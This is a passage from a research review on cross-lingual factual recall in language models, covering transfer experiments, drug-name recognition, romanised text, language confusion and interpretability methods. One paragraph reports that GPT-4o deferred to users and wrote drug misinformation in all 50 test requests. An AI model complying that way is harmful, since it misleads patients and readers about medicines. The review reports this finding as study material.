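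They then varied how much the duplicate tokens shared. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training. The score was 8.6% when each pair of duplicates had to share 20% of these numbers, and 82.7% when they had to share 50%. In another test, each pair started with identical embeddings that could change separately during training. Some pairs diverged, and the score was 78.6%.

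This may explain the effect of script. Spanish and Portuguese share many tokens, including those in most names, while English and Arabic share very few. But the models in the experiment had a harder task than commercial models do. When an invented company appeared only in Arabic documents, the model saw no English text about it, whereas real people and places usually appear in both languages. The models also saw far less text for their size, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter.

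Oji and colleagues tested real facts. They used an English model, which they then trained on Persian text with all mentions of the chosen subjects deleted. The model had to pick the right answer from five plausible options. For an Iranian person's birthplace, for example, the wrong options were other large Iranian cities.

| Training text | Correct in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0 |
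| English, then Persian without the subjects | 32.4 |
| English, then the full Persian text | 46.6 |
| English, then Persian with a similar amount of unrelated text deleted | 47.2 |

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. After training on the filtered Persian text, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the Persian questions about facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% for facts it got wrong in English. For the model trained only on English, the two figures were almost the same (27.5% and 24.1%), so the difference is not just due to some facts being easier to guess.

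Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions did little better than the English-only baseline, while those with between 100,000 and 10 million reached 46% to 51%. This may partly explain why Gaber and colleagues found so little transfer, since their invented facts appeared at most 1,000 times in a language. But frequency alone was not enough, since the model trained on the full Persian text reached 82% for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions.

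People and places from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for globally famous subjects. Facts about them transferred 25.0% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the famous subjects. The model knew about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts in English, so the 25.0% represents roughly six correct answers. The difference in mentions makes the lower transfer rate plausible, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

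The study also shows that it is difficult to remove a fact from the training text in one language. When Oji and colleagues deleted only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, accuracy in Persian was 40.0%, compared with 32.4% when they deleted every mention of the subject. The model had apparently pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. ECLeKTic relies on the absence of a Wikipedia article in the language of the question, which is a much weaker safeguard than either kind of deletion, so its scores probably include some facts that the model learned directly in that language.

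### Following facts through training

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) examined when the languages separate during training. They trained many tiny models, of about 2 million parameters each, and inspected checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The training text, written in two artificial languages, gave invented people's places and years of birth and death. The languages had different words for phrases such as "was born in" but used the same names, cities and years. Between 0% and 30% of the facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one.

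Every model learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language it had read them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Checkpoints showed that the models that later failed in the other language went through an early phase in which sentences in the same language had similar internal representations, whatever they said. In the models that later succeeded, sentences about the same city had similar representations in both languages.

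The researchers measured this by dividing the similarity between statements of the same fact in two languages by the similarity between statements within one language. Across training runs, this ratio had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. It was also about as good as a small test set for choosing the runs that would transfer best.

Two properties of the training text made separation more likely. One was a link between the language and the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model can improve its early guesses by using the language. Blum and colleagues added new facts to even out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and transfer improved, although none of the added facts appeared in both. Transfer got worse when they added the same facts in a way that widened the imbalance. The other property was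 how easy the languages were to tell apart, which is trivial if they share no words or if one has its own script, as Greek does.

These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and learned only four types of fact, so it is unclear whether a large model goes through the same phase. The mechanism would still fit the results for countries, because Arabic text is easy to recognise and often about Arab countries, and both features could lead a model to treat it separately.

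### Separate storage or noisier answers

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that models often store facts in "language-specific silos". Piratla and colleagues argue instead that the languages share the knowledge and that answers are just noisier outside the source language. A single wrong answer fits both explanations, but they predict different results in other tests.

| Test | If each language stores its own facts | If the knowledge is shared but answers are noisier |
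|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times in the other language | Replies are no better than guesses | Replies centre on the right answer |
| Show the model the fact more often in the source language | Accuracy rises only in that language | Accuracy rises in both |
| Let the model reason in the source language | Large gain | No more gain than from extra reasoning in the question language |

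Pooling the replies to repeated questions removed most of the difference between languages, which supports the noise explanation, at least for large models. The small accuracy gap of GPT-OSS-20B also supports it.

The results for invented facts favour separate storage for each language, at least in small models. Gaber and colleagues averaged over hundreds of facts, which removes most random variation. If the models had shared the facts between languages but answered less reliably in the second one, accuracy there should still have risen noticeably with each increase in exposure, but it barely changed. The results of Oji and colleagues are mixed, with some sharing for famous subjects and almost none for rare ones.

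Experiments that change the language a model reasons in give mixed evidence on whether facts are locked in their source language. Diskind and colleagues found that reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 6 points over answering directly. Reasoning in English raised it by 9, and letting the model choose a language after considering where the fact came from raised it by 15, with about the same compute as reasoning in the question language. Noise alone does not easily explain why the choice of language matters so much. But if each fact were locked in its source language, reasoning in that language should have worked best. Instead, models told to use the source language got 51.0% right, slightly less than the 53.1% they got when they chose the language themselves.

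Hints had a similar effect. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%. The model therefore had at least some of the missing facts in its weights, although a title can also give away part of an answer. When given the article itself in the source language, the model scored 96.0%, so it had little trouble understanding one language and answering in another.

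Some errors may instead come from the last step, when the model converts its answer into the user's language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that trace errors to this step, and reports that further training improved recall even in languages the training did not include. Such errors would look random to an observer, but asking again would not fix them if the conversion failed the same way each time.

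Most likely, both explanations hold, each for different facts. Much of what large models learn about subjects that appear often and in several languages seems to carry over between languages, while rarer facts stay more tied to the language of the training text. A direct test would add invented facts in one language to a large model's training text, then ask about each fact many times in another language. Gaber and colleagues controlled the training text but scored each multiple-choice question only once, while Piratla and colleagues collected many replies from models whose training text they could not control.

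## Recognising names, terms and languages

A model that has learned where Rashed Al Shashai is from must still recognise his name to answer a question about him. Suppose most of its training text about him was in Arabic and the question is in English. The Arabic and English spellings of his name are in different scripts, so they share no tokens. The model can learn that both spellings refer to the same man only from its training text, for instance from pages that give his name in both scripts.

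The English spelling may also vary. Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, and its letters can be written in the Latin alphabet in several ways, so English pages could spell his first name Rashed or Rashid and his surname Al Shashai, Al-Shashai or Alshashai. If his name appeared in the training text 1,000 times in Arabic and 30 times in English, with the English mentions split evenly among three spellings, the spelling in the question would appear only ten times.

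The model then combines the tokens into an internal representation of the name. If it has seen the spelling often, this representation lets it retrieve what it learned about the artist. It may mistake a rare spelling for something more familiar, as when Llama-3-70B took the Hindi spelling of Dijon for part of "Rio de Janeiro". Even if the model identifies the country as Saudi Arabia, it still has to produce the country's name in the language of the question.

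A shared alphabet does not always prevent this. The epilepsy drug phenytoin is "fenytoin" in Swedish, and *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) counts English drug spellings in Swedish text as errors. Rare terms are a problem in any script. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of works by the ancient Greek physician Galen and counted a word as rare if it appeared fewer than 50 times in a large, mostly literary collection of Greek. In the two passages where translation failed badly, 42% of the terms were rare and the average quality score was 33.8. Other passages from the same work averaged 19% rare terms and a score of 91.4.

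### Entity alignment and consistent answers

Entity alignment is how closely a model's internal representations of the same person, place or thing match across languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, measured it indirectly by asking models to translate names. They tested 12 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They used 2,619 facts from KLAR, in 17 languages, each with a subject and an object, such as France and its capital, Paris.

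For every pair of languages, the model saw three sample translations and then translated the subject and the object of each fact in both directions. The alignment score averages the two directions:

alignment of A and B = ½ × (share translated correctly from A to B + share translated correctly from B to A)

Liu and colleagues calculated this score for subjects, for objects, and for facts where the model translated both correctly. They also asked the model for the facts themselves in each language and measured consistency as the overlap of correct answers. Across the 136 language pairs, consistency correlated with subject alignment at above 0.7 in every model, and with object alignment at above 0.5. Consistency was almost never higher than object alignment.

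These correlations don't show that alignment causes consistency. A model probably does better on both tests in languages with more training text, and it has to produce the word "Paris" both to translate it and to name the capital of France. Manev later found errors in KLAR, which could also raise the correlations, because a wrong reference name would make the model fail both tests.

Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts, counting a fact as aligned for a pair of languages if the model correctly translated its subject or object in at least one direction. When models got none of these translations right, they recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

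| Model | Aligned facts (%) | Facts recalled in both languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | over 99 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 94 | 35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88 | 24 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 59 | 12 |

Complete failures of alignment are too rare to explain most inconsistency in the better models. Gemma 3 12B failed to recall a fact in both languages in about 127,000 cases, but all four translations failed in only about 1,000. For OLMo 2 1B, which learned mainly from English text, such failures could account for up to 46% of the cases. The true influence of alignment is probably larger, because a model still passes the test if it can translate "Paris" but doesn't recognise the Korean name for France.

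Adding the subject's English name to the question raised average accuracy from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B and from 43% to 56% for OLMo 2 13B, which is better evidence of a causal effect. Unrecognised names therefore seem to cause a small share of the errors in Gemma, a strong multilingual model, and a larger share in OLMo, which was trained mainly on English.

### Brand and generic drug names

One thing can also have several names within a language. Ibuprofen is the generic name of a painkiller that many Americans know by the brand name Advil. Most of the Indian prescriptions in *RxScribe Bench* (2026) identify a medicine only by its brand. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues replaced generic names with brand names in 726 multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two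 physicians reviewed the questions and removed those where the swap changed the meaning, for example where a brand sold only as a cream replaced a drug given by injection.

| Model | Accuracy with original names (%) | Accuracy with brand names (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 89.4 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 87.4 | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1 | 81.6 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 | 69.7 | −6.9 |
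| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4 | 73.4 | +4.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4 | 56.9 | −8.6 |

The average drop across 23 models was about 4 points. Extra medical training did not help. One version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for medicine fell 15 points, from 85% with the original names to 70% with brand names, while the ordinary version fell 7 points.

How often each name appears in training text is a likely cause. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name appeared about 137,000 times and the median brand name 698 times. Models may also have answered some of the original questions correctly from memory, since Dolma contains text that overlaps with 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that this is why the swap did less damage on MedQA, where a model could recognise a question despite the new name. If so, the effect on unfamiliar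 questions is larger than the average effect.

*TxAgent* (2025) repeated the comparison and found a similar gap. It used 3,168 questions about drugs that US regulators approved in 2024, in one version with brand names and another with generic names. GPT-4o got 77.3% right with generic names. No model without tools scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B's 73.0% with brand names, so GPT-4o lost at least 4 points. The TxAgent system, which looks drugs up in official records, scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names.

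The results for cancer drugs were less clear. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o identified dangerous drug combinations about equally well under both kinds of name. But their accuracy was below 26% on questions with four options, about what guessing would achieve, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. In a more informative test, the models rated how likely a patient's symptom was to be a side effect of immunotherapy, and the kind of name used made little difference to the ratings.

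Models also use different names depending on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), model replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline used the brand name Zoloft 17% of the time for clinicians and 35% of the time for people asking on their own behalf.

### Technical and everyday terms

Models seem to handle common medical synonyms better than brand names. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed close to their normal accuracy after single words were replaced with synonyms or misspelled. The 2026 paper makes its own replacements automatically. In one example, "fever" becomes "pyrexia", which means the same thing. In another, "auscultation" (listening to the body) becomes "stethoscope" (the instrument used for it). A lower score after the second kind of replacement could be due to the change in meaning.

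Newer models still miss some equivalent terms. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to check whether statements agreed with medical reviews. The model generally agreed with doctors as well as experts do, but it sometimes rejected a correct statement because the review used a different clinical term for the same thing.

Answers can also change for reasons other than an unrecognised word. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 answered the same final factual question differently depending on who had written the earlier part of an English conversation.

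### Recognising a term in one task and missing it in another

In the exam study, the larger models matched brand names to generic ones more than 97% of the time when asked directly, but their accuracy still fell when a medical question used the brand name. They had evidently learned that the names were equivalent but did not always apply this when answering.

A model predicts its answer from everything in the input, so surrounding words can compensate for a weak link between a name and its meaning. "She took Advil for her headache" shows that Advil is probably a painkiller, while a bare list of medicines helps much less. The exam results are consistent with this. Averaged over the 23 models, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on MedMCQA, which has mostly short questions, and by 2.4 points on MedQA, which describes patients at length. However, the difference could also arise because models had memorised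 some of the questions.

A model can use context to answer a question about a drug, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it has recognised the drug. *TxAgent* includes 626 questions in which a description of the drug replaces its name. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right answer 85.3% of the time, but it both identified the drug and answered correctly only 20.1% of the time.

Models can also infer what a name refers to from only part of it. Many generic drug names have a standard ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, what they were. The models were more likely to treat an invented name as a real drug of the expected type if it had a standard ending than if the ending was also invented.

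To find out how models recognise real drugs, the researchers replaced the beginning of each name, the ending, or both with invented syllables. They recorded the probability p that the model gave to the right answer in each case and calculated three scores:

ending score = (p with only the ending real − p with neither part real) ÷ (p with the real name − p with neither part real)

beginning score = (p with only the beginning real − p with neither part real) ÷ (p with the real name − p with neither part real)

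whole-name score = 1 − ending score − beginning score

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the ending real, 0.2 with only the beginning real and 0.1 with neither. The real name raises the probability by 0.8, and the ending alone raises it by 0.6, so the ending score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The other two scores are 0.125 each, so the model relies mainly on the ending. The researchers averaged each score over ten sets of invented syllables and sorted 653 drugs by which score was highest. They recorded no clear recognition if the real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 over an invented one.

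| How the model recognised the drug (% of drugs) | OLMo 3 7B, definition | OLMo 3 7B, treatment | Qwen 2.5 7B, definition | Qwen 2.5 7B, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | 18 | 26 | 24 | 29 |
| Mainly the ending | 18 | 12 | 32 | 17 |
| Mainly the beginning | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| No single part dominant | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| No clear recognition | 59 | 51 | 38 | 40 |

In the definition task, the models chose what the drug was from four options. In the treatment task, they answered whether the drug was effective for a particular condition. Both models relied on the name's ending less often in the treatment task, so the same name can affect answers differently depending on the question. The comparison is imperfect because the treatment task tested only whether the models treated the drug as real.

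A model that recognises only the ending of a drug's name can confuse similarly named drugs. OLMo 3, for example, described antazoline as if it worked like naphazoline. OLMo's whole-name scores were higher for drugs that appeared more often in its training text, although the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.19). Mo and colleagues found no significant link between reliance on the ending and how the tokenizer split the name. Tokens matter when two spellings share none of them, but how a tokenizer splits a single spelling may matter less than how often the model has seen it.

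Some errors that look like missed names occur because the model defers to the user. In *When helpfulness backfires*, GPT-4o could match a drug's brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet it complied with all 50 requests to write misinformation that made sense only if the two names referred to different drugs.

None of these studies tests the role of context directly by presenting the same name in a full sentence, a list, a table and a short question while keeping everything else the same. Their comparisons also change the task or the exam, so they show that recognition is uneven but not how much of the unevenness is due to format.

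### Romanised and mixed-language text

Many people type their language in Latin letters even when it has its own script. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the Hindi greeting "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") as an example and notes that three widely used question-answering tests, XQuAD, MLQA and IndicQA, contain no such text. Romanised Arabic, known as Arabizi, is also common.

In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. About four-fifths of the Hindi messages and three-quarters of the Telugu ones were written in Roman script. Models labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The researchers scored the models by weighted F1, which combines how often each label is correct when a model gives it with how many of the messages that deserve that label receive it.

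The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on messages in the native script. The gap was largest for Nepali, at up to 24 points. Nepali is related to Hindi, so a model might mistake one for the other when both are in Latin letters, but the labels can't show whether this happened.

People who use different scripts may also write about different problems. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into each language in both scripts. Five models still scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanised versions. GPT-4o's spelling is probably more regular than real users' spelling, so this test may understate the gap.

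Romanisation mainly led models to label more messages as too vague. They gave this label to 12.8% of non-emergencies in native script and 25.2% of romanised ones. They recognised emergencies almost equally often in both scripts (66.8% and 65.4%), and were less likely to label a romanised emergency as harmless (15.3%, compared with 21.2% in native script).

One user wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The message mixes English with shortened Hindi spellings. GPT-4o called the message too vague, even though it described it as a general inquiry in its explanation. It correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script as not an emergency. The study groups messages by script, so it does not separate the effect of mixing languages from that of romanised spelling.

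As with drug names, the model sometimes understood the text but did not use it correctly. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before labelling each translated question, and judged that Qwen3-32B had understood 92% of the romanised Hindi questions it got wrong, compared with 31% for Telugu. On questions it had understood in both scripts, Qwen3-32B scored 74.8% in native script and 70.9% in romanised text. This evidence relies on one model's judgement of another's reasoning, but it suggests that unfamiliar spelling can affect an answer even when the model understands the text.

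Token counts do not explain why models did worse on romanised text than on Bangla script in *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of five dialects of Bangla. Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.40 tokens per character for the romanised text, compared with 1.25 for Bangla script. Latin letters are common in training data, but romanised Bangla is probably rarer there than Bangla script, and its spelling varies from writer to writer. Models can still do well with romanised text. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites RomanSetu, a method that deliberately uses romanised text and matched native-script performance on a range of tasks.

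It is less clear whether romanisation removes information the model needs. Converting romanised Bangla back to its own script with fixed rules recovered almost none of the lost performance, and *5-Dialects-BN* concludes that romanisation had destroyed the information. But the conversion reproduced only 2% to 14% of the texts exactly and left spelling errors in many of the others. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o restore the native script, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5% to 78.0%, almost the same as for messages originally written in it. The languages and tasks were different, but this suggests that a capable model can often recover the missing details from context.

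### Replies in the wrong language

Even when a model understands the question, it can answer in another language or switch to one partway through, a problem researchers call language confusion. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures it by token, by line and for the whole reply. A ten-line Korean reply with one English line still counts as Korean overall, but 10% of its lines are in the wrong language. The same reply fails under the stricter pass rate in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), which requires every line to be in the right language.

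*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) counted replies that contained characters from a script that did not belong there.

| Model | Replies with stray Chinese or Japanese characters (%) | Replies with stray Latin characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |

These rates are low, but they miss confusion between languages that share a script. For example, a Russian reply to a Ukrainian question would contain no stray Latin or Chinese characters. *TLPO* (2026) instead checks the language of the reply, and reports that one model without special training replied in Chinese 99% to 100% of the time when it should have. The test treats English as neutral, so it does not count English words in a Chinese reply as errors.

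Wrong-language replies can also distort measurements of what a model knows. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2 that researchers had trained, on English text only, to forget certain facts. The model then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The researchers scored each reply against a reference answer in the question's language, so Chinese replies to questions in other languages received zero. The model appeared to have forgotten the facts in those languages, but the scores could not show whether its Chinese answers were right.

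## Where inside the model the answer is lost

Researchers examine a model's intermediate computations to find out whether it failed to retrieve a fact or retrieved it but failed to output it at the last step.

### Reading and changing activations

For every token in its input, a model keeps a vector, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations. After the last layer, the model takes the vector of the final input token, h, and compares it with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the scores become probabilities for the next token:

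score of token t = uₜ · h

probability of token t = e^(score of t) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Because the vectors have the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply these formulas to an earlier layer to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there, a technique called the logit lens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used it on Llama-2 as the model translated French words into Chinese. For "fleur", middle layers gave the English word "flower", and the last layer correctly ranked 花 first. Early layers usually give nothing readable, because their vectors are too different from those the final step normally receives.

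A second method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. For example, a researcher can record activations for several hundred statements, label each statement true or false, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, even when the model's answers are wrong. But the model's later layers may not use that information.

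To test what the model uses, researchers change its activations and see how this affects the answer. They can copy a vector from one run into another (activation patching) or add a vector that pushes the model in some direction (steering). These changes can have side effects. In *When Meanings Meet* (2026), patching in a concept also changed which sense of an ambiguous word the model chose, and made it less likely to copy words spelled the same in two languages.

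### From question to answer, layer by layer

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) built the KLAR dataset to trace how Llama-2 7B and BLOOM-560M recall facts. They compared the models' vectors for pairs of questions in different languages. When the two questions had the same meaning, the vectors' similarity rose through the early layers and peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). This held even for English and Arabic, which suggests that the models map questions in different languages into a largely shared space of concepts.

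The researchers then used pairs that differed to work out what the model does in that space. Vectors for two different questions stay similar until the model starts to process what distinguishes them.

| Step | Questions whose vectors start to diverge | Llama-2 7B (32 layers) | BLOOM-560M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the relation ("capital of") | Canada's capital and Spain's official language | From about layer 9 | From about layer 9 |
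| Find the object ("Ottawa") | Canada's capital and Spain's capital | From layer 12 | From layer 15 |
| Convert it to the target language ("渥太华") | Canada's capital, asked in English and in Chinese | From layer 28 | From layer 19 |

The logit lens showed a similar pattern. The right answer rose in the rankings in both English and the target language as the model was retrieving the object. In the last layers, the English version fell while the target-language version kept rising.

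When Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). When it was asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, it had "Amsterdam" in its middle layers but answered "La Haya" (The Hague). On average, wrong answers overtook right ones only in the last layers. Not every example is a clear error. The dataset gives Paris as the capital of Vichy France, so it counts the Dutch answer "Vichy" as wrong, although the government sat in Vichy.

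If the last layers cause these errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear function, fitted for each language on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. But accuracy also rose in English, where the answer should need little or no conversion, by 3.7 points for Llama-2 and 11.4 for BLOOM. The average gains in the other languages were 4.7 and 7.9 points. So much of the improvement probably has nothing to do with language. The test also included the questions used to fit the function, which may have inflated the gains.

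### How often the last step fails

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues counted how many errors arise in the conversion. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and used the logit lens to check whether the right English answer ranked first around layer 21 of 28.

| Outcome | Share of errors (%) | Share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the target language | – | 21.3 |
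| Right English answer inside, wrong final answer | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Right English answer never came first | 78.3 | 61.6 |

So about a fifth of the errors arose at the last step. Wang and colleagues call this step the main point of failure, but they studied only facts that the model got right in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every error, including those on facts the model may not know in any language. Among facts that the model can recall in English, the last step probably accounts for more than a fifth of the errors. Some answers may also have been present in a form that the logit lens could not read.

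The conversion often fails even though the model can translate the word. When Lu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B the English answers to translate, it got 56.1% right. They then calculated the average difference between its activations during translation and during factual recall, and added this difference at layer 21 during recall. In cases where the model had the right English answer internally, this raised the accuracy of its final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because changing the suspected step changed the answers.

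Most of the other errors seem to arise before the model starts retrieving the object. For a question about Thailand's official religion, the word "religion" normally ranks first in the logit lens before "Buddhism" does. At layer 16, a relation word like this ranked first for 43% of English questions and 33% of questions in other languages. If the model has not identified that the question is about religion, it is unlikely to retrieve the right one.

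von Rad and colleagues found the last-step failure again in 2026, in a model that ranked "London" highly in its later layers but did not produce "Londres" in Spanish.

### A shared space that may lean towards English

Researchers disagree about whether the shared space is neutral between languages or closer to English. Wendler and colleagues started this debate with Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. When the answer was a Chinese word, neither it nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer. Their explanation was that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that Llama-2 translates the question into English and starts again.

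Wendler and colleagues used prompts with one-word answers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four other models write whole sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the logit lens before the model wrote the word itself. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words with Gemma 2 27B, 69% with Mixtral 8x22B, 55% with Llama 3.1 70B and 41% with Aya 23 35B, which had the broadest multilingual training. Nouns and verbs were the most likely to appear in English first.

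Schut and colleagues also found that steering vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from text in the output language. They argue that both would work about equally well if the model's space were language-neutral. But another of their experiments suggests that the model shares facts between languages. When they mixed its activations for a question about a capital city asked in two languages, the model generally still answered correctly, and only the language of the answer changed.

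In other models, sharing between languages does not depend on English. BLOOM's training text was only 31.3% English, and its middle layers decoded into a mixture of mostly European languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared representations in models trained on different proportions of English, even when no language dominated the training text. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness activated a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

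A shared space can still reflect particular languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language. Adding the second language changed the positions of English concepts such as "wedding dress" relative to other concepts, and this change was larger than the differences among the English-only models.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations:

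- The logit lens gave the most English.
- The tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's vectors to resemble those of the last layer, gave more weight to the languages of the task.
- A classifier that compared each vector with typical vectors for text in each language also found much less English than the logit lens.

Each method's training partly determines its result. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it can hide an intermediate stage in English, as Wendler and colleagues had warned. The classifier learns from the vectors of text in each language, so it is likely to detect the language of the input. Since nobody can directly observe which language a vector is "in", the study's results cannot show which method is right.

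Activation patching avoids some of this problem. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took passages that a model translated well in one language pair and badly in another. They copied the last input token's vector from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in the vector from a different passage. If the control worked just as well, the vector could not be supplying the passage's content.

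| Model | Layers | English default appears | Content appears | Target language settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, copying in a vector from a successful translation into English could switch a failing run's output to English, whichever passage the vector came from. Content began to matter at layer 17. On reading-test questions that Gemma had got wrong in one language and right in another, copying the vector from the successful run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying vectors from other questions never gave much more than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

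The English signal therefore appears before the content and does not depend on it. This makes English look more like a default output language, which later layers can override, than the language in which the model works out the answer. The order was the same in all three models, although the first two stages were harder to separate in Llama. The experiment changed only the last token's vector, so it could miss information held at other token positions. For example, it rarely switched the output between Norwegian and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, perhaps because the model stores the choice between those languages at other positions.

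The evidence for a largely shared space across languages is strong. Its bias towards English seems to vary with the training text, and the logit lens probably exaggerates that bias.

### Judging whether a claim is true

Ahmad and colleagues used probes to measure how much a model loses between its internal activations and its answer. They gave eight models 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. A typical false claim is "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria". According to the paper's breakdown, all 1,500 claims come from 18 templates in an existing set of encyclopedic facts, although the paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Twin cities, shared borders and official languages make up 73% of the claims.

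The models had to label each claim TRUE or FALSE. The researchers subtracted each model's score for FALSE from its score for TRUE and used AUROC to measure how well the difference separated true claims from false ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They trained a probe for each language on half the claims and tested both the probe and the model on the other half.

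| Model | English, model | English, probe | Other languages, model | Other languages, probe | Other languages, model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.740 | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.704 | 0.857 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.838 | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.888 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.860 | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 0.844 |
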